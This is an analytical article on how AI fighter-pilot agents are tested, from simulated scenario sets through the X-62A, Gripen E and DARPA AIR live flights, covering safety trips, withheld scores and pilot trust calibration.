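The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted its agents to act as simulated enemies for human pilots to train against. Freeman, Watz and Bennett (2019), in *A testbed for developing & evaluating AI pilots*, explain that existing computer-controlled enemies had few tactics and reacted poorly when trainees did something new. They attribute this to developers testing the enemies in only a few unchanging scenarios. An enemy tested this way would "fail unpredictably" once a trainee strayed outside those scenarios, and trainees are supposed to try things that may not work.

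Eight American firms built agents for the programme. Aptima, which led them, explains in *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot training* that the programme's name referred to its modest budget. The agents flew as the "red" side against computer-controlled "blue" aircraft, and software measured their performance. The testbed could run scenarios in batches at high speed, and it stored the results where all the developers could use them.

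The 72 scenarios covered every combination of three presentations (arrangements of the aircraft at the start), four manoeuvres and six fuel and weapon states. Each presentation appeared in 24 scenarios, each manoeuvre in 18 and each fuel and weapon state in 12.

This design makes failures easier to diagnose. If an agent does badly in most of the 12 scenarios that share one fuel and weapon state, that state is the likely cause. The table also shows if the agent fails only when that state coincides with a certain manoeuvre. The drone interceptor's curriculum changed many settings at once, so it couldn't separate causes this way. A tournament has a similar weakness, because each opponent has a different mix of strengths.

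However, a fixed set covers only the conditions its designers thought to include. An agent could win all 72 scenarios and still fail against a manoeuvre that isn't in the set. Developers can also tune their agents to a published list. For example, Lockheed's team chose its AlphaDogfight entry partly by running candidates from starting positions close to those of earlier events.

An agent may get different results even when the scenario is identical. Pope and colleagues found that the same agent, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different models of graphics processor. The differences were around one part in a million, but the agent made 50 decisions a second, so they accumulated and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by truncating the agent's inputs and outputs to fewer decimal places. Testers use the term "test article" for the exact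 version of a system they tested, and for software like this, its description has to include the processor it ran on.

### Whether difficulty has a single order

A scenario ladder assumes that its rungs have one order of difficulty. If rung 3 is harder than rung 1 for one agent, it should be harder for the others, or at least no easier. Two agents in the Not-So-Grand Challenge, D and E, did not fit this pattern:

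| Agent | Score on scenario 1 | Score on scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 100% | 50% |
| E | 13% | 100% |

Scenario 3 was harder than scenario 1 for D but much easier for E. Suppose a tester had made these two scenarios into a ladder with a pass mark of 75%. With scenario 1 first, E would fail and never reach scenario 3, where it had a perfect score. Reversing the order would make D fail at the first step instead. Averaging also hides this difference, because D's average of 75% makes it look better overall than E, which averages about 57%.

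The scores rest on few runs, so they are weak evidence on their own. If they are shares of runs won, a score of 13% could mean one win in eight. With eight runs per scenario, E's jump from one win to eight would be very unlikely to be luck. D's drop from eight wins to four could more easily be luck, and without it E might not have overtaken D. Scenario 3 could have been easy for both.

Lockheed's records have more fights behind them. Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of their agent in 100 fights against each of three opponents, using 50 starting situations and flying each from both sides. One opponent was the first version of the agent. The other two were simpler agents: a "conservative shooter", which tried to hold a firing position, and an "aggressive shooter", which went for close, damaging shots. Versions 10 and 11b had opposite difficulties with the two shooters:

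| Opponent | Fights lost by version 10 | Fights lost by version 11b |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the agent | 15 | 14 |
| Conservative shooter | 26 | 18 |
| Aggressive shooter | 18 | 26 |

These two versions show the clearest contrast among the 13, but chance could account for a gap of eight losses in 100 fights. Ten versions lost more often to the conservative shooter and three to the aggressive one. Twelve of the 13 lost least often to the first version. The order of difficulty therefore seems partly shared, since the same opponent was easiest for most agents but the hardest one varied more.

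In the same results, the first version beat a copy of itself by 58 fights to 18, although an agent that fights its own copy from both sides should win about as often as it loses. The copy that served as the easy opponent may have run with different settings that made it easier to beat than it should have been.

Adding one more handicap to each otherwise identical level, such as a noisier sensor, does not guarantee that each level is harder than the last. A trained agent adapts to the conditions it practised in, so it can do better with less information, which a perfect agent never could. The drone interceptor caught slightly fewer targets after its developers corrected a simulator bug and made its aircraft easier to turn.

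So a scenario's difficulty depends on the agent. When testers rank scenarios by how often agents fail them, the ranking depends on which agents they used, and a group of agents like E would make scenario 1 rank as the hardest. In simulation, testers can easily avoid this problem by running every agent on every scenario, including those ranked above the one it failed, and reporting a separate score for each. Live tests cost too much for that, so the order of scenarios matters more there, and requiring agents to pass one scenario before trying the next can stop a good agent for a reason unrelated to the later scenarios.

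Aptima's answer was to use the best agent for each scenario. With agent D flying scenario 1 and agent E flying scenario 3, the pair would score 100% on both. This suits a training simulator, because the instructor chooses the scenario and so knows which agent to load. In combat, something would first have to recognise which kind of fight was beginning, and a mistake would put the wrong agent in control.

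### What simulated agents have done since

AlphaDogfight pitted one aircraft against another, with guns only and perfect information. Agents from DARPA's programme have since flown dogfights in a real aircraft, and simulated contests have broadened. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* simulates fights between pairs of aircraft beyond visual range, over an area of 200 by 100 kilometres. Each aircraft carries four missiles, and a fight can last up to 15 minutes.

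*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) describes other work in which agents lack perfect information. In one simulation published in 2023, each aircraft's radar reaches 20 nautical miles and covers only part of the sky, and teammates can communicate only within 6,000 feet of each other. In another from the same year, radar errors grow with distance, and the agent uses a network with memory to interpret a series of unreliable readings.

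The survey also found that most studies still simplify sensors, communication and the fights. Many give both sides the same aircraft in equal numbers, and many assume that teammates can always communicate. Researchers outside the military can't easily model sensors realistically, because the performance of real military radar is usually secret.

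## Live dogfights on the X-62A test aircraft

In December 2022, agents from DARPA's programme flew a real fighter for the first time. DARPA had planned to test them on small unmanned aircraft first but skipped that stage. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that going straight to a full-size jet saved a year or more. DARPA could do this because the jet, the X-62A, has a safety system that lets crews fly software that is not yet trusted.

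### An aircraft for unproven software

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force took from the production line and modified to imitate other aircraft. Engineers program in the handling of a business jet, for example, and a simulation computer moves the control surfaces so the F-16 responds like one. The aircraft first flew in 1992. An upgrade finished in 2022 allowed an agent, as well as a pilot, to send commands to the simulation computer.

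Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023) describes a typical flight. A safety pilot in the back seat brings the jet to the right altitude and speed and switches on the simulation. The person in the front seat chooses an agent on a tablet, and a button press gives it control. The safety pilot can shut off the agent and the simulation at any time, which returns the jet to normal F-16 controls.

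The X-62A uses its simulation computer even when the agent is supposed to fly an F-16. Individual F-16s perform slightly differently, so the computer makes the jet behave like a standard one. This makes flights easier to compare, but it removes the variation an agent would encounter among ordinary F-16s.

According to The Air Current, the X-62A monitors more than 200 limits. When it approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the jet and hands control to the safety pilot. The Air Force had proven this system in the late 1990s and did not change it when installing the agents. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, who flew as a safety pilot for ACE, said every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

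The trips work because the F-16's own flight control computer stays in place and doesn't depend on the agent. Engineers could therefore reprogram the simulation computers in less than an hour, with little paperwork, according to *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001), a briefing from the Test Pilot School and the contractor that ran the aircraft. The protection also reduces performance. With the simulation on, the aircraft at that time could pull at most 6.8 g (6.8 times the force of gravity), whereas an ordinary F-16 can pull 9 g.

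### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

The agents first flew the X-62A against simulated opponents. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and an AFRL programme. Breaking Defense put ACE's share at about eight. ACE's agents fought simulated aircraft within visual range, and AFRL's fought a simulated aircraft beyond it. Four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL) supplied ACE's agents, which faced various opponents from various starting positions and fired simulated weapons. Because the opponents were simulated, these flights could test whether an agent could handle a real jet without the risk of hitting a second aircraft.

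Flying against a crewed opponent brought a risk of midair collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the previous few decades. The agents that beat human pilots in simulation had never had to avoid overstressing the airframe, so developers added structural limits before the live flights. Johns Hopkins APL wrote the software that connected every developer's agent to the aircraft, and built training rules and safety protocols into that software.

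Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes the tests that the company's agents had to pass. The agents first flew in simulation, then ran on real aircraft hardware on the ground. Before live flight, an agent was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began as the attacker, and to die in fewer than 10% of those it began as the defender. The company also measured how smoothly the agent used the controls and how accurately it aimed. Shield AI doesn't say how many fights it ran or how good the opponents were, so it's hard to judge the agents' skill from the percentages. In the air, the crew would stop a fight if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another.

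After more flights in April 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks that September fighting an F-16 flown by a human pilot. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, says the tests started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes.

This order makes sense as a ranking by danger, but less so as a ranking by difficulty, because a defender starts at a disadvantage. When the agent defends, the human pilot is behind it and can control the distance between the jets, whereas the agent controls the distance when it attacks. In a nose-to-nose pass, the jets close quickly and neither has long to correct a mistake. The X-62A team could thus order scenarios by danger as well as by difficulty or realism, though simulations don't need a ranking by danger.

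In the nose-to-nose passes, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This was probably their closing speed, since it is the sum for two jets flying head-on at 600 miles per hour each. At that rate they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who waited until the jets were that close to see whether the agent would turn away would have almost no time to act, so the crew had to rely on the agent having already chosen a safe path.

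### Correcting an agent between flights

In the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The software was flight-critical in that it flew the aircraft, but the safety pilot always had another way to fly it.

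Valpiani told reporters that the team had loaded software changes while the jet waited to take off and had switched between versions of an agent in the air between fights. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) quotes him calling this a "paradigm change" in how software is developed. Such quick changes let developers try two versions on the same day against the same pilot. But because the 21 flights tested many versions, a good result from an early flight may not apply to the software that flew in September.

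The team had to make corrections because the real aircraft did not behave exactly as the simulations had predicted. Hefron said in February 2023 that the December flights had no major issues but showed "some differences" from simulation. In April 2024, after the dogfights, he said that gaps remained. He did not publicly say what the differences were or how large, so outsiders can't judge how far to trust the same agents' simulated results.

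Shield AI says that during early flights, pilots noticed its agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to the distance to the target. Engineers built this limit into the agent's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved at the next tests, though it gives no figures.

An attacker that closes more slowly has more time to aim and break off. An attacker 3,000 feet behind its target reaches the 1,000-foot safety limit in about six seconds at a closing speed of 200 knots, and in about 24 seconds at 50 knots.

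The fault may have been in what the simulation rewarded rather than how it modelled the aircraft. An agent that gains points for kills has little reason to approach slowly if it can hit the target anyway and nearly colliding carries no penalty. The agent may have flown just as it had in training, and only the pilots recognised the behaviour as a problem. More accurate aerodynamics in the simulation wouldn't have revealed it. The benchmarks Shield AI lists didn't include closing speed either.

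The flights also improved the simulator. In *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard...*, Copp (2024) reports for the Associated Press that the team fed flight data back into it for further training. Gray told Copp that until an aircraft flies, "it's all guesswork". However, the data can correct the simulator only for the kinds of flying the crews allowed. Predictions of the agents' behaviour below 10,000 feet, for example, would still rely on simulation alone.

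### What the safety limits can hide

Kohler reports that the pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights, and Defense News reports that the two pilots on board never had to take over. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites a DARPA video in which the agency says the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. These reports are good evidence that agents can fly close to another jet within set limits, at least in the fights the team chose to run.

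None of these accounts gives the number of automatic safety trips. A trip hands control to the safety pilot, so the statement that the pilots never had to take over suggests that no trips occurred in the dogfights. But it could mean only that the pilots never chose to intervene. The difference matters because an agent that never approached a limit is safer than one the aircraft had to stop.

A trip also prevents testers from seeing what the agent would have done next. If an agent dives too steeply, the system disconnects it and the safety pilot recovers the aircraft. The testers learn that the agent reached the limit, but not whether it would have pulled out in time. That would be the most important thing to know about an agent flying an unmanned aircraft without such a system.

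A combat drone could carry a safety system like the X-62A's, and then it would be fair to test the agent and its limits together. The F-16 already has a system that takes control to avoid hitting the ground, and it has saved pilots' lives. But when the X-62A's system trips, it gives control to a person in the back seat, and a drone has nobody there. Gray also said that after a trip, things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. That delay is harmless over a test range, but in combat it could give an enemy time to shoot.

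The limits also keep the agents out of some fights. In the last AlphaDogfight match, the human pilot survived longest by leading the agent down towards the minimum altitude. An enemy in war could fly below 10,000 feet, and an agent that had trained and flown only above that height might not be able to follow safely.

A later system intervenes more gently, which makes an agent's mistakes harder to see. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe tests on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot rather than an agent at the controls. They point out that a system that switches abruptly to a safe manoeuvre can be too cautious and may prevent the aircraft from finishing its task. Their alternative, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the command for a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees:

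$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

Here $u$ is the command that the aircraft receives. The weight $\lambda$ is close to 0 when the aircraft is well inside its limits and rises to 1 at the last point from which the backup manoeuvre could still keep it inside them. When $\lambda$ is 0.25, the aircraft receives three quarters of the pilot's command and a quarter of the backup command. The pilot keeps partial control almost to this last point and regains full control after moving away from it.

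Guardrails completed all 14 of its tests over five flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test with a 4 g limit, the pilot pulled hard enough to request far more. The system enforced this limit by capping the command, and the aircraft exceeded 4 g only slightly. Singletary and colleagues recorded the pilot's request alongside the aircraft's response, so they could tell that the system, rather than careful flying, had restrained the aircraft. Testers would need the same two records for an agent, or they could credit it with restraint that came from the safety system.

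### The scores the Air Force has withheld

The Air Force and DARPA have not said who won the September dogfights. Officials cited national security, and Hefron said that asking who won doesn't capture the nuance of the testing. He said the purpose was to show that the team could test agents safely in air combat. Valpiani judged the agents by whether they achieved each fight's objectives while following the same norms as human pilots. He acknowledged that the agents had sometimes behaved differently from what the team expected.

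Hefron has a point about the score, because the fights began from unequal positions and the team switched between agents with different abilities. Losing six fights out of ten would be a poor result for an agent that started behind its opponent, but might be a good one for an agent that started in front. The Air Force could still publish results for each starting position and each agent. Without them, the dogfights provide little evidence about whether the agents fight well.

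The number of fights is also unknown, and can't be worked out from the number of flights because one flight can include several fights. If about eight of ACE's 21 flights took place in December 2022, roughly 13 remain for April and September combined. Defense News and Defense One report 21 flights through September, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights.

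On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A for about an hour while an agent fought a crewed F-16. Copp reports speeds above 550 miles per hour, turns at 5 g and passes within 1,000 feet. By then, the X-62A had made about two dozen such flights since September 2023. Copp writes that some versions of the agents were "already beating human pilots", but gives no scores and doesn't make clear whether they won in the air or in a simulator.

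Kendall said after the flight that he would trust the agent to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight was weak evidence for that, because the agent faced only one opponent and did not have to work out whether it was an enemy. The X-62A flights do support DARPA's (2026) narrower claim that they proved an agent could pilot a fighter in a dogfight.

The human opponents had also agreed to the starting positions and safety rules. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A's tests still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and any mission other than air-to-air combat. By 2026 the tests had begun to include real-world sensors. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that an agent intercepted a crewed jet 27 times using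 a live infrared sensor.

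## Live tests with real sensors, more vehicles and missing information

In the X-62A dogfights of 2023, the agents had perfect information, according to Valpiani. Newer tests have given agents imperfect data from real sensors, and a Swedish team has also cut off one of its agent's sources of information.

### Removing data from the Gripen E's agent

Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German defence company, put an agent called Centaur in control of a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea in May and June 2025. According to Helsing (2025), Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning with self-play, and the project went from concept to live flight in less than six months. Centaur chose the manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. The pilot could take back control at any time.

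On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range. Saab (2025) reports that the team varied the starting distance, the speeds and the aspect (the angle from which one aircraft approaches the other).

These settings largely determine when a missile can reach its target. Suppose a missile covers 30 nautical miles in a minute before it runs out of energy, and its target flies at 600 knots, or 10 nautical miles a minute. The missile can hit the target from up to 40 nautical miles away if the target is flying straight towards it, but from no more than 20 if the target is flying directly away. Varying the settings could reveal that an agent has learned a single firing distance, which would make it waste missiles on fleeing targets or wait too long against approaching ones.

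In some fights, the team also disabled command-and-control data. According to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), an airborne early-warning aircraft, which carries a long-range radar, gave both fighters extra targeting data. Without it, Centaur had to rely on the Gripen's own sensors. This made the test harder in a realistic way, since an enemy would try to jam the data link or shoot down the early-warning aircraft. False data is harder to handle than missing data. Developers can train an agent to fall back on its own radar when a link stops sending data, but a link carrying false positions may seem to be working normally.

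Neither company's announcement gives the number of fights, the scores, or how much worse Centaur did without the extra data. The last figure would have been the most useful, because comparing the same fight with and without the data would show how much the agent depended on it. Without results, outsiders can't check Helsing's claim that Centaur has "human-level capabilities". Marcus Wandt, a test pilot who flew with Centaur, said "it is not a given" that a human pilot would beat an opponent with AI support, but he is also an executive at Saab, which may sell the agent.

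The accounts differ on the first two flights. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) reports that the companies conducted them "via a simulator", while both companies describe all three as flights of a real Gripen E. Perhaps the aircraft was real and the early opponents were simulated. Either way, the third flight is the best evidence, because all the accounts describe a real opponent.

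Saab planned further flights for the rest of 2025. After that, according to TWZ, two Gripens with agents might fight two crewed aircraft, but only in simulation. The extra aircraft would make the scenario harder, but simulating it would make it less realistic in other respects.

### Missiles and an infrared sensor on the X-62A

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that one of its agents had flown the X-62A in missile-evasion tests, in a project called Have Remy. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*, when the system detected a simulated surface-to-air missile launch, the agent took control, chose a defensive manoeuvre and flew it without the pilot touching the stick. The team flew more than 100 test points (individual planned manoeuvres or conditions).

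Lockheed had trained the agent in hours on billions of simulated missions. Engineers and students from the Test Pilot School then checked it in a more detailed simulator, which they had matched to the X-62A's aerodynamics and modified flight controls. After a flight, the engineers replayed the data in simulation, revised the agent and loaded the new version onto the aircraft within hours. The students also helped develop software that measured how closely the real flights matched the simulated ones. Army Recognition reports that the agent's behaviour carried over consistently from simulation to flight, but gives no measurements.

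The aircraft was real but the missile was simulated, so a computer model determined whether the agent had escaped. If the model is wrong, for instance because real missiles turn more tightly, the agent could pass every test point and still be hit in war. The flights are therefore better evidence that a real F-16 can perform the manoeuvres the agent learned in simulation than that those manoeuvres would evade a real missile. Testers can't fire a real missile at a crewed jet to find out, but they could fire one at an uncrewed aircraft carrying the same agent. Because the launch was simulated, the agent also didn't have to distinguish real warnings from false alarms.

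Two months later, the Test Pilot School gave an agent live sensor data. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* dates these flights, called HAVE HEAT, to April 2026. The X-62A carried Lockheed's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds other aircraft by their heat. The agent used the pod's data to steer towards a real T-38 training jet and into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights.

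An infrared sensor gives off no signal that could warn the target. It measures the target's direction well but, unlike radar, doesn't directly measure its distance. An onboard system has to estimate the distance, and errors in that estimate can affect how the agent flies, as they did with the drone interceptor. Neither Kohler nor Lockheed explains how the X-62A's agent obtained the distance to the T-38.

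Lockheed doesn't say how many intercepts the agent attempted, how far apart the jets started or whether the T-38 tried to escape. Even if the agent never failed, 27 successes would be too few to establish high reliability. A T-38 that flew a steady course would have been a much easier target than the drone that tried to dodge the interceptor. But Lockheed's stated aim was only to show that the X-62A could feed real sensor data to an agent and that the agent could act on the data, and 27 intercepts are good evidence of that.

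The school ran a second set of tests in parallel, called HAVE HOLIDAYS. According to Kohler, the school put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft and tested stronger safety rules for keeping an autonomous vehicle within limits its users set. The next upgrade will add a radar and modern data links. The radar could provide the distance measurements that the infrared sensor does not, and testers could then study what an agent does when the two sensors give conflicting readings.

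### Six ordinary F-16s

The Air Force has only one X-62A, so it can't use that aircraft to test a team of agents in the air. DARPA's AIR programme has six modified F-16s. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) describes the original plan, which was to develop agents for fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, in a first phase of 18 months and a second of 30 months. The agents would fly crewed F-16s first and drones later.

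According to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026), engineers added an automatic throttle to the jets so that an agent can control the engine. The F-16's own flight control computer still moves the control surfaces, and other hardware is meant to keep the agent within the aircraft's limits.

DARPA left the jets' core software unchanged, so they are closer to the operational fleet than the X-62A is. The X-62A's simulation computer masks small differences between individual F-16s. An agent that moves between the six jets will have to handle those differences.

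The first flights also proceeded in stages of increasing danger. *U.S. Air Force's VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* reports that months of ground tests came first. In June 2026, pilots flew the modified aircraft to check that it worked safely with the new equipment, and an agent first took control in July. On the flight Aerospace America describes, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land.

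The programme is running developmental and operational testing at the same time. Engineers use developmental testing to check whether a system works and fix it, while crews use operational testing to check whether it is useful in realistic missions. Combining them saves time, but the engineers may change the agent after the crews have judged it, in which case the crews' verdict applies to an older version.

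### What each rung of the AIR ladder adds

In Valpiani's plan, agents that have shown they can handle basic flight move on to dogfights, then one-on-one fights at growing distances, then two-on-two and four-on-four fights. Valpiani didn't say what an agent must achieve at one stage before moving to the next.

The dogfights repeat what agents did on the X-62A, but with the sensors of an ordinary F-16. This is a sensible place to start, because if an agent does worse than its predecessors, the sensors are a likely cause. They could make a large difference because an F-16's radar points forward and loses an opponent who gets behind the jet, whereas a human pilot can turn and look. Valpiani said the agents would have the same limits on their knowledge as human pilots. DARPA's public descriptions don't explain how an agent will follow an opponent outside the radar's view.

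As the distance grows, the fight depends less on precise flying and more on timing. Two jets 40 nautical miles apart, each flying at 500 knots towards the other, meet in 2.4 minutes. In that time, an agent has to find the opponent and decide when to fire and when to turn away. Waiting improves its own shot but also the opponent's. After firing, the aircraft often has to keep tracking the target by radar to guide the missile, so it can't always leave at once. An agent could be excellent at dogfights and still misjudge these decisions. Increasing the distance gradually lets testers see at what range its performance starts to fall.

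With two aircraft on each side, the agents have to cooperate while also managing their weapons and following safety and training rules. A simple calculation shows how fast the problems of avoiding collisions and dividing up targets grow. Suppose each agent picks one opponent at random without telling its teammates:

| Fight | Pairs of aircraft that could collide | Chance that the agents cover every opponent |
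|---|---|---|
| One-on-one | 1 | 100% |
| Two-on-two | 6 | 50% |
| Four-on-four | 28 | 9% |

Real agents won't choose targets at random, but the figures show how much they gain from coordinating and would lose if an enemy jammed their communications. They also show why two-on-two is a useful intermediate step. Two agents can divide the targets by a simple rule, such as each taking the opponent on its own side, but a rule for four has to keep working as aircraft cross paths and drop out of the fight.

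The last test, a live four-on-four fight, would need eight modified jets if agents flew every aircraft, and DARPA has six. At least two of the aircraft would therefore need human pilots or have to be simulated. Human opponents would make the better test, since they could try tactics the agents had not met in self-play. The test would also require at least four of the six modified jets to be working on the same day.

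Electronic warfare has no fixed place in this order. If testers introduced jamming only in four-on-four fights, they would have trouble telling whether a defeat came from the jamming or from poor teamwork. Running each size of fight with and without jamming would separate the two causes, as the Not-So-Grand Challenge did with fuel states and manoeuvres. That would take many more flights, so testers would probably have to run most of the combinations in simulation.

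### How far AIR had got by December 2026

The July flights tested basic flight rather than combat, so they came before the first rung. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reported in August that DARPA would expand the tests from single aircraft to several over the next 12 to 24 months, or between August 2027 and August 2028. In September, Aviation Week still described combat beyond visual range as "the next step". By early December, there was no public report of AIR's F-16s flying a two-on-two fight.

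The programme's simulations are further ahead. Li and Castor (2026) studied simulated two-on-two intercepts that autonomous agents flew in support of AIR, and tested whether four kinds of machine-learning model could predict the winner and spot tactical errors. The result of a long four-on-four fight doesn't show which decision caused it, but a sharp change in the predicted winner could help testers find the moments worth examining. Testers would first have to confirm that the models are accurate on real flights, since Li and Castor's results come from simulation.

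DARPA has also continued to pay for software development. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence* reports an $11.4 million order for one contractor, STR, to continue its work. Valpiani left DARPA at the end of July, and Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland took over the programme.

After the live flights, the agents are due to go to the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. An agent that completes every stage of testing in an F-16 will have to repeat at least part of it in its new aircraft. The F-16 tests are realistic because they use the F-16's own sensors, communications and handling. An uncrewed jet will differ in all three and will have no pilot to take over. Valpiani's description of AIR as "kind of the final step in proving out the technology"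 therefore seems too strong.

### Did earlier US tests rely on perfect information?

Along with the remark about "perfect" information and simulations on the X-62A, Valpiani told Aerospace America in July 2026 that all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on AI combat autonomy had used "some kind of simulation" in place of what a human pilot experiences.

Valpiani's remark about the X-62A fits the dogfights of 2022 and 2023. The opponent in September 2023 was a real F-16, so "simulations" can't refer to the aircraft itself, but the agents could still have received its exact position instead of having to find it by radar. The remark was already out of date as a description of every X-62A flight, because the HAVE HEAT flights had used a live sensor and a live target three months before the interview. Lockheed announced those flights on 4 August, after the interview. Valpiani, a former commandant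 of the Test Pilot School, may not have known about them, may not have been free to discuss them, or may have been thinking only of the dogfights.

The broader claim is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as a simulation. If any simulated element makes a test a simulation, every X-62A flight is one because of the aircraft's simulation computer. AIR's flights would be simulations too, since its agents will fire simulated weapons and software will calculate where the missiles would have gone. If only the sensors have to be real, HAVE HEAT had already met that standard for the Air Force. The Gripen E had met it a year before that, although Valpiani was speaking only of American research.

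HAVE HEAT tested one sensor on a unique research aircraft, with one agent pursuing one jet. AIR is still new in that it is meant to combine the sensors, communications and flight characteristics of ordinary F-16s, and then to put several of those aircraft in the same fight. As of December 2026, most of this was still only planned.

### OFFSET and the load on one operator

DARPA had already tried increasing the number of vehicles on the ground and at low altitude. Its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme developed swarms of small drones and ground robots to help infantry in cities, and held field exercises at military training sites between 2018 and 2021. DARPA planned to grow the swarms from about 50 robots covering two city blocks for up to half an hour to 250 robots covering eight blocks for up to six hours.

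The number of robots per block rises only from 25 to about 31, while the mission becomes 12 times as long. Small battery-powered drones can usually fly for less than an hour, so during a six-hour mission the swarm must keep replacing drones that land to recharge. Tactics that work for half an hour could fail for this reason alone. The plan also changes several settings at once, a weakness it shares with the drone interceptor's curriculum.

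At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a team led by the defence company Raytheon had one operator control 130 real robots and 30 simulated ones. DARPA had planned for 250 real robots, about twice as many. It was still a large live test, in a mock town with real buildings, radio problems and breakdowns. The enemy was much less realistic, because printed tags stood in for many of the things the robots had to find or avoid, and these couldn't adapt to the swarm's behaviour.

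Julie Adams, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University, and two co-authors measured how hard the operator of that team's swarm was working. They used an algorithm that combined five components of workload, including mental, visual and physical effort, into one estimate. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but the operator still completed the missions. Adams and her co-authors concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots of different kinds.

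That conclusion is fair for the conditions they studied, with an operator who knew the system well. The frequent overload suggests that the operator had little spare capacity to deal with an enemy who jammed the radios or fed the robots false information. Mission results alone wouldn't have revealed this. The same measurement would be useful for AIR, because DARPA wants its tests to lead to human pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft, possibly while flying their own jets.

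## Whether pilots' trust follows the agent's reliability

A pilot who commands several aircraft has little time to check what each one is doing, so the pilot has to trust them. DARPA's 2019 plan required that trust before agents moved on to harder fights, which works only if pilots' trust matches the agents' reliability.

### Calibrated trust in numbers

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a SoarTech briefing (Taylor, 2022), uses three probabilities to define the two ways trust can be badly calibrated, or out of line with the agent's reliability. $P_{\text{auto}}$ is the chance that the agent succeeds, $P_{\text{man}}$ is the chance that the pilot would succeed flying manually, and $P_{\text{trust}}$ is the pilot's estimate of $P_{\text{auto}}$.

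$$\text{Overtrust: } P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}} \qquad \text{Undertrust: } P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}$$

An overtrusting pilot leaves the agent in control when the pilot would do better. An undertrusting pilot takes over when the agent would do better. Suppose a pilot believes that an agent wins 70 fights in 100 wherever the fight starts:

| Start | Agent would win | Pilot's estimate for the agent | Pilot would win manually | What the pilot does |
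|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent | 90 | 70 | 80 | Takes over (undertrust) |
| In front of the opponent | 50 | 70 | 60 | Leaves the agent in control (overtrust) |

If half the fights start each way, the agent wins 70% overall, just as the pilot believes, so a single question about overall trust would reveal no problem. But the pilot makes the worse choice for both starts and wins 130 fights out of 200. Always using the agent or never using it would win 140, and making the better choice for each start would win 150.

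These definitions suit a pilot deciding whether to take over, but a gate requires a stricter standard. Suppose the pilot would win 40 fights in 100, the agent would win 60, and the pilot thinks the agent would win 90. Leaving the agent in control is the right choice, so it is not an error under Taylor's definitions. But a tester who promoted the agent based on this pilot's estimate would be relying on a figure 30 points too high.

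### How researchers measure trust

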